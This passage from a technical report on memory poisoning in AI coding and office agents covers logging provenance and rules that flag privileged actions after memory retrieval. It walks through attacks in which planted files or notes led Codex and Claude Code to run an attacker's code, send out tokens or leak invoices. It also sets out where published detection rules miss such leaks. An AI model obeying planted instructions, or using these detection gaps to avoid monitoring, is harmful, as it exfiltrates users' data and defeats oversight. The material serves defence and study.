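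Attackers have already used a closely related route. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a file called AGENTS.md that the security company Forever Security found on a customer's computer in or before October. Developers use files with this name to give coding agents standing instructions. This one was meant to make OpenAI's agent, Codex, install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the attempt. Nobody knows how the file got there, but a website can save one to the Downloads folder without the user's approval.

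In Forever's tests, Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90 per cent of attempts, usually with a harmless substitute for the malicious package. Codex had to be working in a folder it trusted. It first changed its own computer-wide settings, so every later session also ran the attacker's command. The researchers also wrote a similar file for Claude Code, which followed it about half the time and sent the user's login token to their server.

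This attack works much like memory poisoning: an outsider's text is stored on the computer, the software loads it as trusted instructions, and the agent executes code. It is not memory poisoning in the usual sense, because the agent did not write the AGENTS.md file itself. Since a real attacker carried it out, it is stronger evidence of hostile intent than any of the demonstrations.

Ox Security, another security company, found similar instructions in add-ons for agents. It examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Of the agent skills it flagged as suspicious, 26 per cent contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and 44 per cent contained instructions to send data out. These figures cover skills that people download, not ones that an agent writes for itself.

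An attacker who already has access can also use memory to send new orders to a compromised agent. Rehberger suggested in 2024 that ChatGPT's memory could be used this way. In November 2026 the security company Darktrace demonstrated a version of this with Claude Code, as reported in Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026). The researchers assumed that the attacker had broken into a developer's computer and stolen the Claude credentials. They then created a memory store, a set of text files on Anthropic's servers that agents can use between sessions. Claude Code read each job from one file and wrote the results to another.

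In nine jobs, the agent mapped a simulated company network, found a working password and uploaded a 1 GB file. The researchers had turned off the confirmation prompts for tool use. All the commands and results passed through the address that Claude Code normally contacts, so the traffic looked like ordinary use.

Darktrace has not seen attackers use the technique, and it told Anthropic about the work as a courtesy because there was no vulnerability to report. Tim Bazalgette, Darktrace's chief AI officer, told Help Net Security that exposure on any platform depends partly on what a stolen key can access and partly on whether the customer can see writes to the memory store. A standard Claude API key gives access to memory stores, while credentials issued through OAuth login do not.

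## What must be logged to connect a retrieval with an action

Suppose the finance department discovers that a month's invoices went to an outside address. The assistant's tool-call log contains the email and its recipients, but an investigator also needs to know which note supplied the address and where that note came from. The log includes a search of the notes only if the assistant used a tool to search them. If the framework retrieved the note instead, the assistant appears in the log to have added the address on its own.

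Leong uses the term "retrieval observability" for whether an agent's access to memory produces a logged tool call. This depends on how developers built the agent. If a retrieval isn't logged, improving a detector that reads only tool calls can't make up for the missing entry. Detectors that examine the model's internal state or the embeddings used in retrieval don't have this limit.

### The retrieval-to-action provenance graph

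Leong represents the flow of information from memory to action as a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way edges that never loop back. There are four kinds of node:

- Write nodes save or update a record.
- Retrieval nodes bring a record into the context.
- Processing nodes turn what was retrieved into something else, such as a draft.
- Action nodes are tool calls directed outside the conversation.

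Each node v has an operation type, a time and a value observable(v), which is 1 if the operation produces a logged tool call and 0 otherwise. An edge from one node to another means the second used the output of the first.

When the accounts assistant searches its own notes, the path is:

save note (logged) → search notes (logged) → compose message (not logged) → send email (logged)

When the framework retrieves the notes, it is:

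save note (logged) → framework searches and inserts notes (not logged) → compose message (not logged) → send email (logged)

The log contains the write in both cases because the assistant saves notes with a tool. If the software instead created the note by summarising the session, the write would be missing from the log too. Leong therefore treats whether writes can be observed separately from whether retrievals can.

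The log is guaranteed to contain the retrieval only if every path from the stored text to the action passes through a logged retrieval. The accounts assistant would fail this test if its search tool were logged but its software also loaded a summary of earlier sessions without logging it, because the outside address could reach the action through the summary.

In Leong's data, one defence removed the tool for reading memory, but the model qwq:32b obtained the planted text through document retrieval instead. Of the 40 attacks that succeeded against this defence, 31 left no memory retrieval in the log.

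### The matched test

Leong compared the two routes on GPT-4.1, with 60 trials of each. In one, an agent built with the LangGraph framework had to call a memory tool to get the planted text. In the other, the software searched a vector store and inserted the results, and the agent had only email tools. The log contained a memory retrieval before the email in all 39 successful attacks on the LangGraph agent, but in none of the 57 successful attacks that used framework-side retrieval.

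The result was 0 of 57 because the agent in that arm had no memory tool, so its log could not have contained a memory call. This result shows that attacks can succeed in an agent whose log never contains the retrieval, but it doesn't measure how often attackers evade detection. A company can check for this gap in its own agent by looking at how memories enter the context, without running an attack.

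The 39 of 39 result is also largely due to the design, because the agent had to fetch the outside address from memory before it could use it. Leong describes this half of the claim as nearly true by definition. Across eight sets of trials, covering four models and two ways of sending data out, a logged retrieval preceded all 289 successful attacks. Those attacks came from only 87 distinct scenarios, and repeated trials of one scenario tend to give the same result. None of the eight sets was large enough by itself to rule out a 10 per cent exception rate.

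A logged retrieval of the planted record doesn't prove that the text first reached the model that way, because an agent can look up a rule that is already in its context. In a further experiment with the planted rule in the context and a copy in the memory store, Gemini 2.5 Pro fetched the copy in all 108 trials, and GPT-4.1 did the same. Leong had earlier interpreted low retrieval rates as a sign that agents with the rule in context don't look it up, but has withdrawn that interpretation.

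When the store held no copy of the planted rule, Gemini still listed the names of the stored records. It also tried four times to look up records that did not exist, using names it had made up from the rule. Failed lookups are worth logging because a request for a nonexistent "invoice copy rule" suggests that the rule reached the model by another route.

### From sequence to cause

A tool-call log records which calls the assistant made and when, but not whether one call used another's result. It can show that the assistant searched its notes before it sent the email, but not that the email used anything the search returned. The assistant might have looked up Harlow's payment terms and taken the outside address from a summary that the framework had inserted. In one of Leong's experiments, the planted rule arrived through the context, and in 12 of 40 successful attacks the agent fetched unrelated,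 harmless facts before sending the email. Ordinary work also produces this sequence, which leads to the false alarms discussed in a later section.

To link a retrieval to an action, an investigator has to compare their contents. If the outside address appears in the retrieved note and in the email's recipient field, but not in the clerk's request or anywhere else in the context, the note is the likely source. Leong made a similar comparison for memory writes and found that the agent had saved the attacker's text in all 37 successful attacks that were flagged because a save came before a send.

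Even the order of tool calls can be uncertain, because a model may request several in one response. In the GPT-4.1 version of the lookup experiment, Leong could verify the order for only 184 of 324 sessions. If the assistant requests a search and an email in the same response, the search can't have supplied the address, because the model wrote the email's arguments before the search ran. The log should therefore record which model response each call came from and when the call ran.

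### The fields of a usable event

Leong defines the graph for a single session, but the accounts attack spans two sessions three weeks apart. Investigators can link the sessions only if the logs record the same identifier for the memory write and the retrieval. The table shows invented log entries for the three relevant events.

| Field | Write | Retrieval | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 09:14:20 | 24 March, 16:02:11 | 24 March, 16:02:19 |
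| Session | 118 | 204 | 204 |
| Agent | Accounts assistant | Accounts assistant | Accounts assistant |
| User | First clerk | Second clerk | Second clerk |
| Operation | Create note | Search notes | Send email |
| Record identifier | Note 57 | Note 57 | – |
| Origin | Supplier's email, message 8841 | Supplier's email, message 8841 | – |
| Trust level | Low | Low | – |
| Content hash | a41f | a41f | – |
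| Arguments | Text of the note | "Harlow invoices" | Recipients: Harlow and the outside address |

The session number connects the email to the search, and the note number connects the search to the memory write. The note's origin then leads to the supplier's message, which the company may still have in a mail archive even if a clerk deleted it. If a search returns three notes, the log needs all three note numbers, or the investigator won't know which notes the model had read.

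trackr.live's *Agent Memory Poisoning Survives the Session* gives a similar minimum for writes: the record's identifier, the session and user, a content hash and the record's origin. For retrievals, the blog recommends logging the record's identifier and comparing it with the agent's next action. Most companies have none of this data, it argues, because they treat the memory store as part of the application's internal workings and never send its activity to their security logs.

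A content hash is a short code computed from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and any change almost certainly gives a different one. The matching codes in the table indicate that nobody altered note 57 between the write and the retrieval. If the codes differed and the log contained no update, something must have changed the store without using the agent's memory functions. Cisco's attack on Claude Code changed the memory files this way. A log of the agent's own writes would have missed the attack, but a hash taken each time the software loaded the files would have changed.

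Origin is the hardest field to fill in. trackr.live suggests four labels for the source of a text: user, tool, retrieved document and the agent's own inference. It adds a separate trust level because an internal database and a stranger's web page can both count as tool output. Mem0 and Letta can store such labels but, at least in their 2025 releases, do not assign them automatically, so developers have to add them when the agent saves a record.

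The label for inferences can hide where a note's content came from. The assistant worded the billing detail itself, so a developer might label the note as the agent's inference, although the content came almost unchanged from the supplier's email. trackr.live warns that the label becomes meaningless if developers use it for text lifted from a tool result. A summary written at the end of a session may combine a clerk's instructions with several emails, so its log entry needs a list of sources.

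The log also needs to link each new memory to the records it may derive from. When an agent follows a planted instruction and saves what it did as a new memory, as in MemoryDojo, the new record has its own identifier and hash, and neither identifies the original. If each write event lists the memory records that were in the context at the time, an investigator who finds the planted note can also find the notes that may derive from it.

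### What OpenTelemetry defines

Framework-side retrieval becomes visible once the framework records it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording how software runs, publishes common names for such data, so developers don't have to invent a format. OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. A trace connects the spans that belong to one request.

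OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a retrieval span for fetching information from a vector database or search system. This span is separate from the one for running a tool, so software can record a retrieval that the model never requested. Leong thinks developers can use this to get around the observability limit with tools they already have.

With default settings, a retrieval span still omits the most useful information, which is the search text and the list of retrieved documents. As of April 2026, both were optional fields that developers had to turn on. Without the document list, the log would record a retrieval at 16:02:11 but not mention note 57.

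Memory operations came later. *feat* (nagkumar91, 2026), a draft contribution that would make OpenTelemetry record what Mem0 does, reports that reviewers had already cut the proposed memory spans to five fields: the store, the record, the record's content, the search text and the number of results. They moved the agent and conversation identifiers to a follow-up proposal.

| What an investigator needs | What OpenTelemetry defines | Limit |
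|---|---|---|
| Session | Conversation identifier | Not among the retrieval fields; postponed for memory spans |
| Agent | Agent identifier | Postponed for memory spans |
| Record | Record identifier for memory, document identifiers for retrieval | Document identifiers are off by default |
| Operation | Operation name | A memory search may appear as a general retrieval |
| Later tool call | Tool name, call identifier, arguments and result | Arguments may contain sensitive data |
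| Origin, trust level and content hash | No dedicated field | Developers must add their own |

The fields for tool calls come from *Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's list of field names for generative AI. The missing conversation identifier matters less within a single request, because the trace already connects the retrieval to the email. But a session with several requests may produce several traces. If the assistant retrieves the note while answering one question and sends the invoices after the next, the conversation identifier may be the only thing that could link the two spans. OpenTelemetry allows developers to add it to other spans themselves.

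In LangChain, an operation name doesn't always show whether a retrieval read from memory, because the same retriever component fetches both documents and memories. An early version of nagkumar91's draft labelled every LangChain retrieval as a memory search. The contributor then changed the default label to general retrieval and used the memory label only when the developer had marked the source as memory. A security team that looks only for memory searches could therefore miss retrievals from memory sources that the developer hadn't marked.

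These conventions are still changing. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had not yet made an official release from it on 21 August. By then they covered memory operations as well as retrieval. Wang also points out that spans appear only if the framework or an added component produces them, so the conventions alone are not enough.

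Some products already build on the memory fields. Latitude's *Memory* describes a monitoring service that stores each write as a new version of the record, with the full text and a link to the session that caused it. An investigator can then see who wrote and read a record, and how its wording changed. The history depends on correct identifiers for the store and the record. Latitude compares the store to a code repository and the record to a file within it.

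Companies that use tracing for security also need to check what share of traces they keep. Engineers often store only a sample, which is enough to find a slow database. But if a company keeps one trace in ten at random, it has only a one-in-ten chance of still having the trace of the single write that created note 57.

### What Microsoft asks for

Microsoft's guidance on agent memory covers the information that OpenTelemetry leaves out. It recommends logging every time a memory is created, read, updated or deleted, with the identity involved, the time, the source and the provenance. It also recommends labeling each stored entry with its source, identity, time and model version. Because reads are included, the logging recommendation applies to retrieval by the framework as well as to searches by the agent.

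Microsoft also wants companies to track where a memory has spread and to keep enough history to investigate an incident and restore an earlier state. The records should go to the company's central security monitoring system, where analysts can compare them with other signals. In Microsoft's own set-up, assistants with memory send audit events to Purview, its data governance product, and security teams analyse the memory data in Sentinel, its monitoring product.

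The guidance sets goals but leaves the event format to the developer. It does not specify a content hash or a way to connect a memory read to the tool call that follows. One measure it suggests is the percentage of memory operations logged with full provenance, which is useful if the company includes operations the framework performs. If the company counts only the agent's tool calls, the result could be 100 per cent even while the framework inserts unlogged notes into every session.

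### How long to keep the logs

A planted record can lie dormant, so a log retention period that suits ordinary incidents may be too short for memory poisoning. trackr.live gives the example of a record planted on day 0 that takes effect on day 45. If a company deletes write events after 30 days, the entry that would identify the record's source is gone before anything suspicious happens.

Write logs must be kept for at least the longest time a record may lie dormant plus the time it takes to notice and investigate the harm. If the note about Harlow takes effect after 45 days and the company discovers the leak 60 days later, the write log must go back at least 105 days. Because dormancy is hard to predict and a record can take effect for as long as it remains in the store, it is safer to keep the write event until the record is gone, and then for the investigation period as well. For a Bedrock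 session summary kept for the maximum of 365 days, that would mean keeping the write event for more than a year.

Storing the origin with the record helps but does not replace the log, because deleting the record also deletes the origin label, and an attacker who can edit the store can change the label. trackr.live recommends a signed log or one that only accepts new entries.

Once the company has identified note 57, it needs retrieval events to find the other sessions that retrieved the note and check what the assistant did in them. If the retrieval log covers only the last month, the company can trace the attack to the supplier's email and still be unable to list the invoices that leaked.

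trackr.live expects a dispute over the cost. Its illustrative platform has 4,000 daily users whose agents save 6 to 12 records each, or 24,000 to 48,000 writes a day. Over a year this comes to between 8.8 and 17.5 million events. At an assumed one kilobyte per event, they would take up 9 to 18 gigabytes, a modest amount for a platform of that size. Security monitoring systems usually charge far more per gigabyte than ordinary storage does, but a company can move older events to a cheaper archive. Retrievals would add more, since each one may return several records.

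### The privacy cost

Privacy is a stronger reason to limit logging. An assistant's memory may include people's health, finances or bank details, and a full log copies all of it to a place that more staff may be able to access. When a user deletes a memory, the text may stay in the log for months. trackr.live notes that long retention also increases the amount of personal data a company has to search when someone asks to see or erase what it holds. Microsoft also lists log volume and retention as things to balance against privacy and data minimisation.

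One compromise is to keep the full text briefly and a reduced entry for longer. trackr.live suggests that the long-lived copy should hold only identifiers, origin, trust level and hashes. For the accounts assistant, that copy would still connect the email to note 57 and the note to message 8841. But if someone had deleted the note, the investigator could no longer read it, and the hash could confirm its wording only against an exact copy found elsewhere. The original email's hash would not match the note's, because the assistant had reworded the supplier's message.

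Hashing also protects short, predictable values poorly. Someone with access to the log could compute the hash of every possible account number of a given length and look for a match. A hash that depends on a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays out of the log.

The later tool call raises the same issue, because its arguments may contain an email's full text. To connect the leak to the note, the investigator needs the recipients and perhaps the attachment names. The long-term log can usually omit the email body and the invoices themselves.

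## Rules that flag a privileged action soon after a retrieval

A retrieval-to-action rule raises an alert when a privileged action follows a memory retrieval in the same session within a set time. For example, the accounts assistant searched its notes at 16:02:11 on 24 March and sent the invoices eight seconds later. A security team can write a rule for this sequence if the log contains both events.

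### The rule and its clock

Let r be the retrieval of one record and a be a privileged action. The rule raises an alert if three conditions hold:

- session(r) = session(a)
- 0 < t(a) − t(r) ≤ W
- F(r) = 1

Here t(r) is the time the record entered the context, t(a) is the time of the tool call, and W is the window length. F(r) is 1 for a first-time retrieval and 0 otherwise. A search that returns three notes counts as three retrievals with the same time.

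The window starts at the retrieval because the time between the write and the action is unpredictable. The planted note, note 57, had been in the store for three weeks. A window that started at the write would have to last at least 21 days to include the email, and the assistant would send many harmless emails in that time. A window that starts at the retrieval needs to last only a few minutes, however long the note had been stored.

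Some products log only writes to memory. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) explains that Microsoft 365 Copilot adds an entry with a MemoryUpdated field to the customer's audit log whenever a memory changes. Analysts can combine this field with other data in Microsoft's monitoring products. Microsoft also wants to make it possible to trace how a memory influenced later interactions, but it describes no equivalent field for reads. A rule that relied on MemoryUpdated alone would have to measure time from the write rather than the retrieval.

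Starting the time window at retrieval removes the problem of dormancy only if the agent retrieves records selectively. If the software instead loads a whole memory file when the session begins, the window starts then. An invoice email sent an hour later falls outside a five-minute window, even though the planted line has been in the context the whole time.

### Three meanings of "first-time"

The condition F(r) = 1, which requires a retrieval to be the first within some scope, is meant to reduce the number of alerts, since an assistant that relies on its notes will read them before much of its ordinary work. Its effect depends on how that scope is defined.

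| First-time test | Catches | Misses | Baseline it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search of the session | An action soon after the agent first consults its memory | An action based on a record that a later search returned | None, and no record identifiers |
| Record new to the session | An action soon after a record first enters the context | An action that comes more than W after the record first entered the context | Identifiers of the records retrieved so far in the session |
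| Record new to the agent | An action soon after the agent's first retrieval of a record in any session | Every harmful action in later sessions, if the first retrieval led to nothing | Identifiers of all records the agent has ever retrieved |

Every record that a session's first search returns is new to the session, and so is every record that is new to the agent. The new-to-the-session test therefore raises every alert that the other two tests raise. It also removes the fewest harmless alerts, because most retrievals in a short session return a record for the first time in that session.

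The new-to-the-agent test is the most selective, but it lets the rule flag an action only after a record's first retrieval. Suppose, in line with most of the MemoryDojo results, that each retrieval of a planted record has a 23 per cent chance of causing a harmful action, independently of the others. Within ten retrievals, about 93 per cent of such records would cause harm, but only 23 per cent would do so at the first retrieval. The rule would therefore catch the first harmful action for only about a quarter of the harmful records. If the test accepted the first five retrievals of each record, that share would rise to almost four-fifths, but the rule would also raise more alerts on harmless records. The independence assumption probably understates the share caught by the original test, because some planted records work nearly every time and others never do.

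This test is almost useless for a memory file that the software always loads, because the planted line is new to the agent only in the first session after it is written, and the harmful request may come weeks later.

A developer also has to decide what identifies a record. If the rule tracks only identifiers, it misses an attacker's change to note 12, because the assistant has retrieved note 12 many times. Also tracking a hash of each record's content makes the rule treat the altered note as new.

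The scope can also be a person or a group. *Exabeam Agent Behavior Analytics* (Chelmo, 2026) describes alerts from the security company Exabeam for a user's first violation of an AI guardrail, with separate versions for the department and the whole organisation. For the accounts assistant, a note might be new to the second clerk but not to the first. A per-user test would raise more alerts than a per-agent test, because a note would count as new the first time each clerk retrieved it.

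### The three tests on one log

The log below is invented and expands session 204, in which the invoices leaked. The window W is five minutes. In earlier sessions, the assistant had retrieved every note in the log except notes 57 and 63. A clerk had saved note 63 that morning to record the address of a new stationery supplier.

| Time | Event | Notes returned or recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 15:40:05 | Search notes | 22, 23, 24 |
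| 15:41:30 | Send email | The company's own warehouse |
| 16:02:11 | Search notes | 12, 57, 31 |
| 16:02:19 | Send email | Harlow and the outside address |
| 16:20:00 | Search notes | 12, 57, 31 |
| 16:20:10 | Send email | Harlow and the outside address |
| 16:30:00 | Search notes | 63, 44, 45 |
| 16:30:09 | Send email | The stationery supplier |

Each of the four emails came within five minutes of a search, so a rule without a first-time condition would flag them all.

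| Email | No first-time test | First search of the session | New to the session | New to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:41:30, harmless | Alert | Alert | Alert | – |
| 16:02:19, leak | Alert | – | Alert | Alert |
| 16:20:10, leak | Alert | – | – | – |
| 16:30:09, harmless | Alert | – | Alert | Alert |

The first-search test used its only window on a question about deliveries and missed both leaks. The other two tests caught the first leak but missed the second because note 57 was no longer new by 16:20. An analyst who promptly investigated the first alert would also find the second email, but without that investigation the copies could continue unflagged for the rest of the session.

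Neither test can distinguish the planted note from the clerk's new note about the stationery supplier, because both notes were new and an email followed each within seconds. If a clerk had asked about Harlow's billing details a week earlier, the new-to-the-agent test would also have missed the leak at 16:02:19 and flagged only the harmless email to the stationery supplier.

### The Foundry rule

Among published rules, the closest match is one that David Alonso released on 8 June 2026 for Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents. Its title is "Foundry - Agent memory poisoning (write or recall to sensitive action)", and the full code is in KQL Search's *Foundry Agent Memory Poisoning*. Alonso wrote it in KQL, the query language of Microsoft's security products. Every hour, it examines the last three hours of monitoring data in five steps:

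1. It collects memory events, with the agent's name, the conversation identifier, the type of operation and the text of the memory.
2. It selects the recalls whose text contains any of 19 phrases typical of prompt injection, and finds the times of the first and last such recall in each conversation.
3. It collects calls to tools whose name or type matches one of 21 entries, including sending email, running code, querying a database and uploading files. From these it keeps only the time of the earliest call in each conversation.
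4. It joins the two results where both the agent and the conversation are the same.
5. It raises an alert if the earliest sensitive call came no sooner than the first matching recall and no later than 30 minutes after the last one.

A second signal needs no tool call. Any memory write that contains one of the phrases raises an alert by itself.

Unlike the formal rule, this query has no first-time condition, requires the retrieved text to look suspicious, and counts only one privileged action per conversation.

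The phrase list limits the rule the most. The planted note says to copy Harlow's invoices to an outside address, which matches none of the 19 phrases, so the rule would raise no alert on session 204. It would miss other planted notes that only state a false fact. The rule also works only if the log includes the memory's text, which developers may leave out for privacy.

Phrase lists match harmless text too, because people often express preferences as orders. trackr.live guesses that a broader list of commanding phrases would match 10 to 15 per cent of the memory writes on its illustrative platform, or several thousand a day. The Foundry rule's longer phrases should match less often, but the rule also counts creating a message in a conversation thread as a write. A user who types one of the phrases can therefore trigger the memory-write alert even if the agent saves nothing to long-term memory.

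The third step has a less obvious flaw. Suppose that in session 204, note 57 had contained one of the phrases. The first matching recall would be at 16:02:11, but the earliest sensitive call was the harmless email to the warehouse at 15:41:30. Because that email came before the recall, the time test would fail and the rule would miss both leaks.

A later run may correct this, depending on the schedule. If the query runs on the hour, the runs at 17:00 and 18:00 still include the harmless warehouse email. The run at 19:00 looks back only to 16:00, so the leak at 16:02:19 becomes the earliest sensitive call and the alert appears almost three hours late. If the assistant had emailed the warehouse at 16:01, every run that included the leak would also have included that email, and the alert would never have appeared.

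To fix the flaw, the rule has to compare every matching recall with every later sensitive call. Choosing a different single pair does not work. Leong tested whether an agent's earliest recall came before its latest email, which avoids the Foundry flaw as long as there is no time limit. In session 204, those two events are 50 minutes apart, so with a five-minute window the test would also miss the leak that came eight seconds after a recall.

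The 30-minute limit in the Foundry rule is looser than it appears, because it runs from the last matching recall, which can come after the sensitive call. If an agent recalls a suspicious memory at 13:00 and 15:00 and makes its first sensitive call at 14:50, the rule raises an alert even though the only recall before that call was 110 minutes earlier.

The join can also connect unrelated events. The query includes entries without a conversation identifier and treats all such entries for an agent as one conversation. A recall for one clerk could then match a tool call for another clerk.

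### Other published rules

Several published rules detect changes to memory but not what the agent does afterwards. Two of them use Sigma, an open format for rules that search logs. CraftedSignal's *AI Agent Data Theft via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) lists one that searches Windows process-creation logs for suspicious memory writes by agents. This rule might miss a note that an agent saves through a program already running, because saving it starts no new process. Security Arsenal (2026) published a rule that detects the creation or modification of agents' memory and instruction files.

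Alonso's earlier rule for Microsoft 365 Copilot, in KQL Search's *Copilot Memory Context Poisoning*, covers more than one session. It flags changes to an agent's memory or instructions that contain suspicious phrases or were made by someone other than the agent's owner. It also raises an alert if the same phrase appears in an agent's responses in at least three conversations within seven days. That could reveal a planted memory that keeps resurfacing, but the rule does not require a privileged action.

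Other rules monitor tool use without considering memory. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High Risk Filesystem or Execution Tool Invocation* searches individual prompts for text associated with running commands, such as the names of command-line programs. Splunk's *Suspicious MCP Activities* covers unusual tool use and abnormal sequences of calls over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Mooney's *MCP security risks* describes rules from the monitoring company Datadog that detect either sudden increases in tool calls or arguments that differ from a tool's past ones, and that can combine the two signals.

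Agent Threat Rules, an open rule format modelled partly on Sigma, matches patterns in a single piece of text, such as a prompt or a tool call's arguments. The project's documentation, copied in Socket's *agent-threat-rules*, lists only two of its 421 categorised rules under data poisoning, the category that includes memory manipulation. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* reports that these patterns cannot match paraphrased attacks.

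Some rules have first-time conditions, but for other events. Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* raises an alert when a program changes an AI tool's configuration files for the first time within a set history window. The rule covers most of Claude Code's settings folder, so it might detect a script like the one Cisco used, but it might miss the script if the program running it had changed those files before for a legitimate reason. Alonso (2026) also published a rule that uses up to 14 days of data to find unexpected changes in agents' tool descriptions.

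None of these rules requires a first-time memory retrieval followed by a privileged action. The complete rule is therefore a construction from published parts, with the link between recall and action from the Foundry rule and the comparison with past events from rules like Elastic's. It could work as follows:

1. Build a history of the records each agent has retrieved, with their identifiers and content hashes.
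2. Select the recent retrievals whose record is missing from that history.
3. Pair each one with every later privileged call in the same session, and keep the pairs no more than W apart.
4. Put the record, its origin, the tool and the arguments in the alert, so that an analyst can judge whether the record influenced the call.

The history must end where the period under examination begins. If an hourly rule examines the last three hours and the history runs up to the present, the history already contains the retrieval that the rule should treat as new. With a 14-day history, a note about a supplier that invoices once a month counts as new every month, because its previous retrieval is too old to be included. This repeats harmless alerts, but it also means the rule can flag a planted note that triggered no privileged action the first time it was retrieved.

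Another of Alonso's queries, KQL Search's *Agent Memory Operations*, provides part of the history by listing an agent's memory reads and writes over seven days. It includes the conversation and a sample of the text but no record identifier. A developer could identify records by a hash of the full text instead, but two notes with the same wording would then count as one.

### How long the window should be

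A time window of a few minutes suits an agent that works without pauses, because it usually acts within seconds of reading its notes. It works less well for conversations, where a user may take longer to reply. If the assistant drafts the invoice email at 12:55 and the clerk approves it after lunch at 14:00, a five-minute window misses the leak.

Counting tool calls avoids this problem, because the email is still the first call after the search however long the clerk takes. But an assistant that retrieves the note once and then processes 40 invoices may make dozens of calls before it reaches Harlow's. Retries can also inflate the count. trackr.live's *Tool-Call Divergence* warns that in LangChain and LangGraph they can record the same call two or three times.

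A window can also be relative to the length of the conversation, as in Alonso's *Foundry Session Context Contamination* from KQL Search. This rule covers conversations with at least five logged operations and flags those with an untrusted web address or a suspicious phrase in the first quarter and a sensitive tool call in the last quarter. If the same method were applied to note retrievals, it would miss the leaks in session 204, because the assistant first retrieved note 57 in the second quarter. The quarters also shift as a conversation continues, so a call in the last quarter when the rule runs may be in the third quarter the next time it runs.

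In principle, the window should last as long as the retrieved record is in the model's context, often until the session ends. Chelmo argues that short windows suit agents poorly and that security teams should analyse whole sessions, although his company sells a product that does this. With a session-long window, almost any privileged action after a retrieval would trigger the rule, so it would need other conditions to keep alerts manageable.

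### Which tools count as privileged

The Foundry rule's list of 21 entries has no payment tool. If a planted note gave the accounts assistant a false bank account for Harlow, the assistant could pay the attacker without triggering the rule. The list includes querying a database, which often only reads data. It also includes "fetch", which the query also treats as a type of memory read. A memory tool with that name could count as both the recall and the sensitive action, so one lookup of a suspicious record could raise an alert.

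Fixed lists of names will always have such gaps, because developers choose their own names for tools. trackr.live recommends that a company give every tool in its registry a sensitivity score, with high scores for tools that send messages or change data, and mark the tools that bring in outside content.

A score for the whole tool can still be too coarse. In Unit 42's attack on Amazon Bedrock, the agent leaked booking data through a tool for reading web pages. To cover this case, a developer can treat any call as privileged if its arguments can carry data to an address outside the company. Under that definition, the 15:41:30 email to the warehouse would not be privileged, because the warehouse belongs to the company.

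Writing to memory could also count as a privileged action. Microsoft describes a hypothetical case of delayed tool invocation in which the assistant saves attacker-defined content days after reading the attacker's document. CraftedSignal recommends treating every memory write by an agent as a security event. If an agent saves something in almost every session, adding every write to the rule would produce far more alerts. Adding only writes that follow the retrieval of an untrusted record would still cover cases where the agent copies a planted instruction into a new note.

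### Untrusted origin and matching arguments

If the log records where each note came from, the rule can flag an action only if the retrieved note came from an untrusted source. Suppose clerks typed every note in session 204 except note 57, which came from the supplier's email. A rule with this requirement and no first-time condition flags both leaks and neither of the harmless emails.

A real log would be harder to interpret. Genuine suppliers also email their preferences, so the assistant would hold many accurate notes with the same low-trust label as note 57. Each could trigger an alert the next time the assistant emails the supplier who sent it. Promotional prompts planted through links would pass as trusted input from the user.

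Alonso's context contamination rule has an origin condition, which takes the first web address in a tool call's arguments and result and checks whether the site is on a list of trusted websites. This check is of little use for a supplier's email, which may contain no web address. It also accepts everything on a trusted site, including comments by strangers.

The rule can also automatically compare the retrieved record with the call's arguments, as an investigator would. In session 204, it would match the outside address in both leaked emails to note 57. It would also match the stationery supplier's address to note 63, where the assistant got it, so this check alone would flag one harmless email too. If the rule also required the record to have an untrusted origin, it would flag only the leaks.

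Argument matching works best against planted records that supply a value, such as an address or account number. A planted instruction to skip a check may leave no matching value in the payment call. Exact matching can also miss attacks that plant an address. In one of Leong's experiments, it would have missed 7 of 40 successful attacks because the agent sent the email to a different attacker address from the planted one. The proportion could differ elsewhere, since the planted rule in these trials was in the context rather than the memory store, and the test scenarios drew on a shared set of addresses.

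The rule can also take the user's request into account. For agents that read web pages, trackr.live suggests dropping the alert if the user asked for a particular page to be summarised and emailed, but keeping it if the agent chose the page itself. For the accounts assistant, the rule could ignore recipients the clerk named and flag those that appear only in a low-trust note.

Besides first-time retrievals, a security team can look for records that are repeatedly retrieved before unusual actions. According to trackr.live, this is a much stronger signal than anything in the memory write, because it does not depend on the record looking suspicious. In session 204, the agent retrieved note 57 before sending two emails to an address that no clerk had named. The team would keep counting across later sessions, when the note is no longer new to the agent, but a record stands out only after it has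 caused harm more than once.

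## How well retrieval-to-action rules work

Leong tested a simple retrieval-to-action rule in a single-author preprint. In an earlier version, Leong recommended the rule as a first filter, followed by a check on the message's recipient. In the current version, Leong withdraws that recommendation and concludes that the rule does not work as a detector on its own. The rule catches nearly every attack in which the agent has to use a logged memory tool, but it also flags a large share of harmless sessions.

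### What the rule catches

The rule flags a session if the agent looks up a stored fact before it sends an email. It has no time window or first-time condition, so it is broader than the rules in the previous section.

When the agent could get the attacker's address only through a logged memory tool, a lookup came before all 289 of the successful attacks in Leong's trials, as described earlier. The research plan, fixed before the trials, also set a target of showing that exceptions were rarer than 10 per cent, which none of the planned sets of trials met. When n independent scenarios produce no exceptions, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is:

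1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

This falls below 10 per cent only when n is at least 35. The largest set had 33 scenarios, which gives 10.4 per cent. Combining two sets gives 35 scenarios and 9.9 per cent, but the plan did not provide for combining them.

The trials covered two ways of sending data out, email and document sharing. In the document-sharing trials, the request also included an instruction to check memory, which made the agent more likely to do so before acting. Leong did not test payments, deletions or changes of access, so the result doesn't extend to them.

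Even a reliable sequence doesn't help if the detector doesn't recognise the tools in it. Leong trained a classifier on sessions where the memory tool had one name, then applied it to 51 successful attacks where the tool had another, and it flagged none of them. After Leong mapped both names to the same operation, the classifier flagged 46.

### What the early scores measured

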